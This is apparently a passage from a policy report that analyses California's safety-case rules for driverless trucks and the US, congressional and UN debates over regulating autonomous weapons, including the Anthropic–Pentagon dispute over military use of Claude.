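Mileage alone can't prove that a system is safe, so California also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

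Aurora completed a safety case before its first driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Its main claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five narrower claims support it:

- The truck drives safely when everything is working ("proficient").
- It stays safe when a part fails ("fail-safe").
- The company finds and fixes safety problems as they arise ("continuously improving").
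- The truck stays safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events ("resilient").
- The company itself deserves trust ("trustworthy").

Engineers divide each of these into smaller claims until they reach one that a test or document can support directly. Aurora has published the framework but not most of the evidence, so the following is an invented example of what a small part of the "fail-safe" branch might look like, using the fault from the TuSimple crash:

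```
Claim: the truck never steers on an out-of-date command
    Reason: the steering computer rejects any command older than 0.02 seconds
        Evidence: it rejected all 10,000 old commands in a test
        Evidence: two engineers reviewed the code
    Assumption: the clocks of the two computers agree
        Evidence: none yet
```

The main advantage of this format is that it makes missing evidence visible, as in the last line. A reviewer could easily overlook the assumption about the clocks in a 200-page safety report, but in a safety case they can see that the claim depends on something nobody has tested.

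The format doesn't guarantee that the argument is complete. If no one at the company had thought of old commands, this branch would be missing, and a reviewer might not notice. A company also writes its safety case to reach a particular conclusion. Engineers who have spent years on a truck may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons to delay the launch.

It matters a lot who checks the safety case. In Texas, Aurora judged its own case good enough. In California, the DMV will evaluate each case and may bring in outside experts under contracts that keep company information confidential. Each case must cover at least 14 safety topics and must also address equipment faults, dangers that arise when everything works as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. Companies objected that this went beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected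 the objection.

There are two reasons to doubt that the review will be thorough. Companies have to submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence, rather than the evidence itself. The application fee is also only $3,275, which at $200 an hour would pay for about 16 hours of an expert's time, hardly enough to read a serious safety case. The DMV has other money, but it will need to hire or borrow people with enough expertise to challenge Aurora's engineers.

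### A person in every truck?

The Teamsters' best argument is that a driverless truck can do much more harm than a robotaxi. Peter Finn, a co-chair of Teamsters California, said the trucks are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speeds. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so a truck 16 times as heavy as a robotaxi and traveling at 65 miles per hour instead of 35 has about 55 times as much of it. It seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence of safety for such a vehicle, and nobody has driven enough miles to provide it.

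A person on board could also deal with problems that develop slowly, such as a smoking brake or a police officer waving traffic onto the shoulder, and could move a truck that was blocking emergency responders. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with responders by driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares and traffic cones.

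California requires companies that operate driverless vehicles to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. A bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin of California would set the same two limits nationally. These rules are useful, but an 80,000-pound truck with a failed computer may be unable to move even if the company responds in time.

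A permanent safety driver would do less to prevent accidents caused by sudden errors, which leave too little time to react. The requirement would also remove most of the financial reason for automating the truck, as the union surely understands. The union describes self-driving trucks as "an existential threat" to its members' livelihoods, which is a legitimate reason to oppose them but a separate one from safety.

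The companies argue that human drivers are also dangerous because they get tired, drink and look at their phones, and that every year of delay keeps them behind the wheel. In ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, the owner of a trucking company at the Port of Oakland said driverless trucks would make it easier to find drivers, keep them and keep them out of accidents. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). An opinion article from the think tank R Street Institute, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), accuses the union of obstructing progress.

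The effect of delay on safety depends on the size of the fleet, and for 200 trucks it is small whether driverless trucks prove safer or more dangerous. Two hundred human-driven trucks covering a total of 20 million miles a year would have about 0.34 fatal crashes a year. Replacing them with driverless trucks would prevent one fatal crash every six years if the driverless trucks are twice as safe, or cause an extra one every three years if they are twice as dangerous.

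If driverless trucks took over a tenth of the country's truck miles, the same assumptions would mean about 280 fewer fatal crashes a year or about 560 more. So the companies' argument against delay is weak for the first few hundred trucks and very strong for the next hundred thousand, provided the trucks are safer. The union's argument about unproven technology also becomes much stronger as the fleet grows. This suggests that a company should be able to start small with a good safety case, and should have to produce better crash statistics each time it wants to expand.

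California's DMV can limit the size of a fleet, so it could require companies to qualify for larger fleets in stages. But the rules apparently set no schedule for this. The mileage requirement applies mostly at the beginning, when it provides the least evidence of safety.

### Do the rules compete with research?

For the most part, California's rules and safety research depend on each other. A regulator can't evaluate a safety case for a learned model without methods for testing such models, and a company has more reason to pay for those methods if its permit depends on them. The rules require evidence "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices", but the standards for AI in vehicles are still immature. NHTSA is funding a research partnership to develop the first national performance standard for automated vehicles, but the $5 million it is spending over three years is very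 little, about the price of a few dozen heavy trucks.

After deployment, a truck company that wants to make certain changes to its operations must drive another 250,000 test miles, up to 200,000 of which can be in other states, and submit an updated safety case. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from a different level of automation to different days of operation. It makes sense to require new evidence before a company lets its trucks drive in snow, but adding Sundays to the schedule hardly seems to justify the same requirement. Engineers who spend months collecting routine miles also have less time to look for faults.

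A better rule would require whatever evidence is relevant to the change. For trucks that will start driving at night, that might be simulations with pedestrians in dark clothing, a few nights on a test track and 20,000 miles of night driving with a safety driver. For a new steering computer, the evidence should include a test of whether the truck keeps going straight when it is sent an old command.

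## The dispute over rules for autonomous weapons

In California, a trucking company must describe its safety evidence to the state before it can run trucks without a driver in the cab. The US military, by contrast, reviews its own autonomous weapons, mostly out of public view. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, and in November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate one.

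Some people want stricter rules because they think the software makes too many mistakes, which engineers could in principle fix. Others want them because they think software should never choose whom to kill, however accurate it becomes.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

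In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the requirements described here may have changed. The secretary of defense must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

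The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander could exercise all of that judgment beforehand, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and leave the rest to the software. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is misleading, because it is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop.

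America's allies use similar language. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The people applying each policy decide what "appropriate" means.

The requirements for testing are more specific. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show operators what state it is in and how to switch its functions on and off. After any change to the software, the armed forces must check that the critical safety features still work.

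Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces put them into use. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of policy take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous
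- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use nonlethal, nonphysical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

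Whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on how specifically its operator selects the target. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects one particular formation of enemy tanks and lets the software pick among them, but not if the operator specifies only a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify. By the Ukrainian account, its operators sent it to one gas station, where the software was to find a propane tank. The propane tanks at a single station could well count as a particular group, so a similar American weapon might not need senior review. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it detected on the way, a review would clearly be necessary.

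### What it does not forbid

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This includes weapons that select people as targets. Such weapons can't use the exemptions for defensive systems, so they normally need approval from three senior officials, who may grant it. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyberweapons or unarmed craft.

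Human Rights Watch objected that the revision kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous. Secrecy is at least as serious a problem. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. A later law requires annual reports to Congress's defense committees through 2029 on the autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. Congress should therefore know more than the public, which still can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

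A review also needs staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

### What testing can show

Suppose a weapon's software identifies tanks and attacks them. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent, by the same 3/m rule that applies to truck mileage. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 tests without a mistake. Engineers can easily run 3,000 recorded videos through a computer, but few armies can afford to fire 3,000 missiles in tests.

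The limit is valid only for conditions like those in the tests. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates in three conditions, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of cases that occur in each, the overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃

The following figures are invented.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of tests | Share of battlefield cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear view | 1% | 90% | 30% |
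| Smoke or snow | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Decoys | 60% | 1% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | | About 2% | About 31% |

The software is the same in testing and in combat. Only the mix of conditions differs, and the enemy controls much of it. An enemy who learns that decoys work will use more of them. This is the biggest difference from testing a truck, since other drivers very rarely try to fool it.

Testers can improve on a single average error rate by reporting the rate for each condition separately and by having a team play the enemy and try to deceive the weapon. But the team can try only the tricks it thinks of, and an enemy may get hold of the weapon. Ukrainian officials say they read data from the unencrypted computer of a Russian drone. Anyone with a copy of a weapon's targeting software can try thousands of decoys on it until one works.

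A change of setting can be just as bad. Software trained to recognize military trucks in a desert may have learned to rely partly on the sand around them, and may then fail in a city. The directive sensibly requires the armed forces to monitor changes in a weapon's surroundings and decide when the weapon needs more testing. They must also demonstrate that they can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behavior.

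In a war, quick reprogramming conflicts with careful testing. If a unit gets new software every week and a full test takes three weeks, it will always be fighting with software that nobody has fully tested. Engineers can automatically rerun the old tests after each update, which should show whether the update broke something that used to work, but not whether the new version can handle a new enemy tactic.

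Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause an incident, because a bad enough one could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis.

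### Congress and the September hearing

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to turn much of the directive into law through a draft defense bill it finished on June 10 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

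The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NHTSA refused to collect near-miss reports from truck companies, so the Senate committee's plan for weapons is stricter in this respect than the federal rules for trucks.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to slow the military down. The bill also assigns weapons checks to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. A much smaller office running more tests would probably test less thoroughly. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

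At the congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, the witnesses who doubted the value of human approval warned that military targeting may move faster than people can verify it, Oliverio reported.

Arithmetic supports them. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes 30 minutes, the military needs 30 analysts to keep up. With only ten analysts, either 40 targets an hour go unchecked or each check shrinks to ten minutes. In both cases, the military can still have a person approve every strike and truthfully say so. A minimum time or staffing level for each check would address this problem more directly than another requirement for human judgment.

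### The talks in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

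A group of government experts has nevertheless produced a draft. Its 2025 version covered weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It had two levels:

- States would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, for example because nobody can limit their effects to military targets.
- For all other autonomous weapons, states would ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would do this partly by limiting the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers.

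A requirement for "control" is stricter than the American directive, which requires only judgment. A commander can use good judgment in launching a drone that he can't control afterward.

In September 2025, 42 states told the group they were ready to negotiate from its draft. The convention's review conference on November 16–20, 2026 was the chance to start negotiations. The week before, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether the conference would be another missed opportunity. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

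The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons did not produce a treaty mandate. They ran through the night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, with what Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes as a minimal consensus. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, the conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. That account emphasizes Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both the United States and Russia. Since the new mandate also requires consensus, either country can block the next step too.

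Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Governments did that for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and many countries gave up both weapons. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend themselves. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise be most tempted to leave when they expect a war.

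### Four positions and their weaknesses

The International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban has a good technical basis as well as a moral one. A tank is recognizable from most angles, but a surrendering soldier, whom the law protects, may look almost the same as one who is about to shoot. A farmer with a rifle can also look like a fighter.

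However, an autonomous weapon can kill people without targeting them, as when a drone attacks a truck and kills its driver. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for propane tanks, so a ban on weapons that select people might not have covered it. The ban seems worthwhile for the cases it covers, but it would leave out many of the ways autonomous weapons can kill civilians.

Limits on targets and places would cover more. The Red Cross wants these too, and they are the most practical part of the expert group's draft. For example, a weapon might be allowed to attack only radars, for a few minutes, within an area of a few square kilometers where no civilians are present.

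The time limit makes the weapon much safer without any improvement in its software. Suppose six civilian cars an hour pass through a drone's search area, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each for a target. The probability of at least one mistake among n cars is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The risk is therefore about 2 percent over ten minutes, when about one car passes, and 22 percent over two hours, when about 12 do.

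Other countries would find such limits very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army may be able to extend a search time from ten minutes to two hours by changing one line in a settings file. Some military tasks, such as hunting for mobile missile launchers, also require long searches over large areas. An army that is losing will be strongly tempted to widen the limits.

The United States and Russia prefer national reviews to a new treaty. They argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. This is true, and a state that reviews its weapons honestly could find many faults that a general treaty would miss. But the military would be reviewing weapons it wants to use, usually in secret and under standards it can waive, so a state that doesn't care about civilians can approve any weapon. Defenders of national reviews could fairly reply that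 such a state would also ignore a treaty, but a treaty would at least give others an agreed standard to judge it by.

The case for faster development is that better target recognition could spare civilians. NSPM-11 states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A weapon that can reliably tell an ambulance from an armored vehicle is better than one that can't. The Boko Haram experiment suggested that many Americans would accept autonomous drones that made fewer mistakes than human pilots.

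As with Maven in Somalia, however, total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If better software cuts civilian deaths per strike by 30 percent but lets an army carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 40 percent (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). The extra strikes might shorten a war, but nobody can assume they will. There is therefore a good argument for funding this research, but not for dropping other rules in the expectation that it will succeed.

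### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most prominent argument from reliability in 2026 came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and wanted to keep selling to the military. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

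Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. His objection would no longer apply if the software became reliable enough. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defense, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon's response mostly concerned who should decide. Emil Michael, its head of research, worried that the armed forces would get used to a company's model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency. The statement to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command" rather than the software.

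The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Making a use of Claude lawful wouldn't make the model more accurate, and the company that built a model probably knows more than its customers about how it fails. But Anthropic could be right about its product and still have a weak claim to decide how an elected government fights a war. A supplier can reasonably refuse to sell for a particular use, and an army can reasonably avoid depending on that supplier.

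Neither side seems to have published a comparison of the error rates of Claude and trained people on the same targeting task, which would be needed to settle the question of reliability. A large language model like Claude is a poor fit for a small attack drone such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, so the dispute probably matters more for software that plans strikes or coordinates many drones.

In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, including labeling it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring were mixed, with some favoring each side.

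NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position government policy in June. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and gives priority to research on those qualities. The government therefore agrees that military AI must be reliable, but it wants to judge for itself whether a system is.

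### Which rule would have changed each drone case?

None of the main proposals would clearly have prevented any of the military cases examined here.

| Case | Ban on weapons that select people | Limits on targets and places | US directive of 2023 | Senate committee's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Excludes unarmed craft | Might help through shared incident records |
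| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | Might not cover it | Would forbid the attack if Russia joined and complied | Doesn't bind Russia | Doesn't bind Russia |
| Somalia strikes, from 2017 | Irrelevant, since people approved the targets | Probably irrelevant for the same reason | No senior review | Could reveal which strikes used AI |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Irrelevant, since people approved the target | Probably irrelevant for the same reason | No senior review | Could reveal why the software recommended the site |

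The directive didn't apply to the drone boats in June 2025 because they apparently carried no weapons. Its requirement that controls show a weapon's current state would have been very useful to the towboat captain. A year later, the Navy fired live ammunition from the same type of boat. It would make sense to apply the directive's safety requirements to any craft that the military intends to arm, starting with its first unarmed tests.

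A repository of incidents might have helped prevent the second collision. If the communication breakdowns that Reuters' source described contributed to both accidents, the people testing boats a month later could have learned of the problem from an entry about the first. It is far from certain, though, that they would have read it and recognized the same fault.

Limits on targets would have been the rule most relevant to the Zaporizhzhia attack. However, intentionally attacking civilian objects was already a war crime, and Russia helped block the treaty. A new treaty might make using such weapons more politically damaging, but it probably would not have stopped this attack.

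The Somalia and Minab cases involved AI-assisted targeting, which the directive barely restricts. Software that suggests or ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous at most, as long as an operator selects each one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the military should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That could require the Pentagon to test Maven as a weapon, including how it handles old records. This would be a significant improvement, because errors in a target list can kill more people than one faulty drone.

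A simpler rule might have saved the school. Targeting software could block a building from being sent to a commander unless someone had examined a recent image of it, just as the TuSimple truck should have rejected an old steering command. That check would be harder for staff to skip than the warnings they reportedly skipped before the Minab strike.
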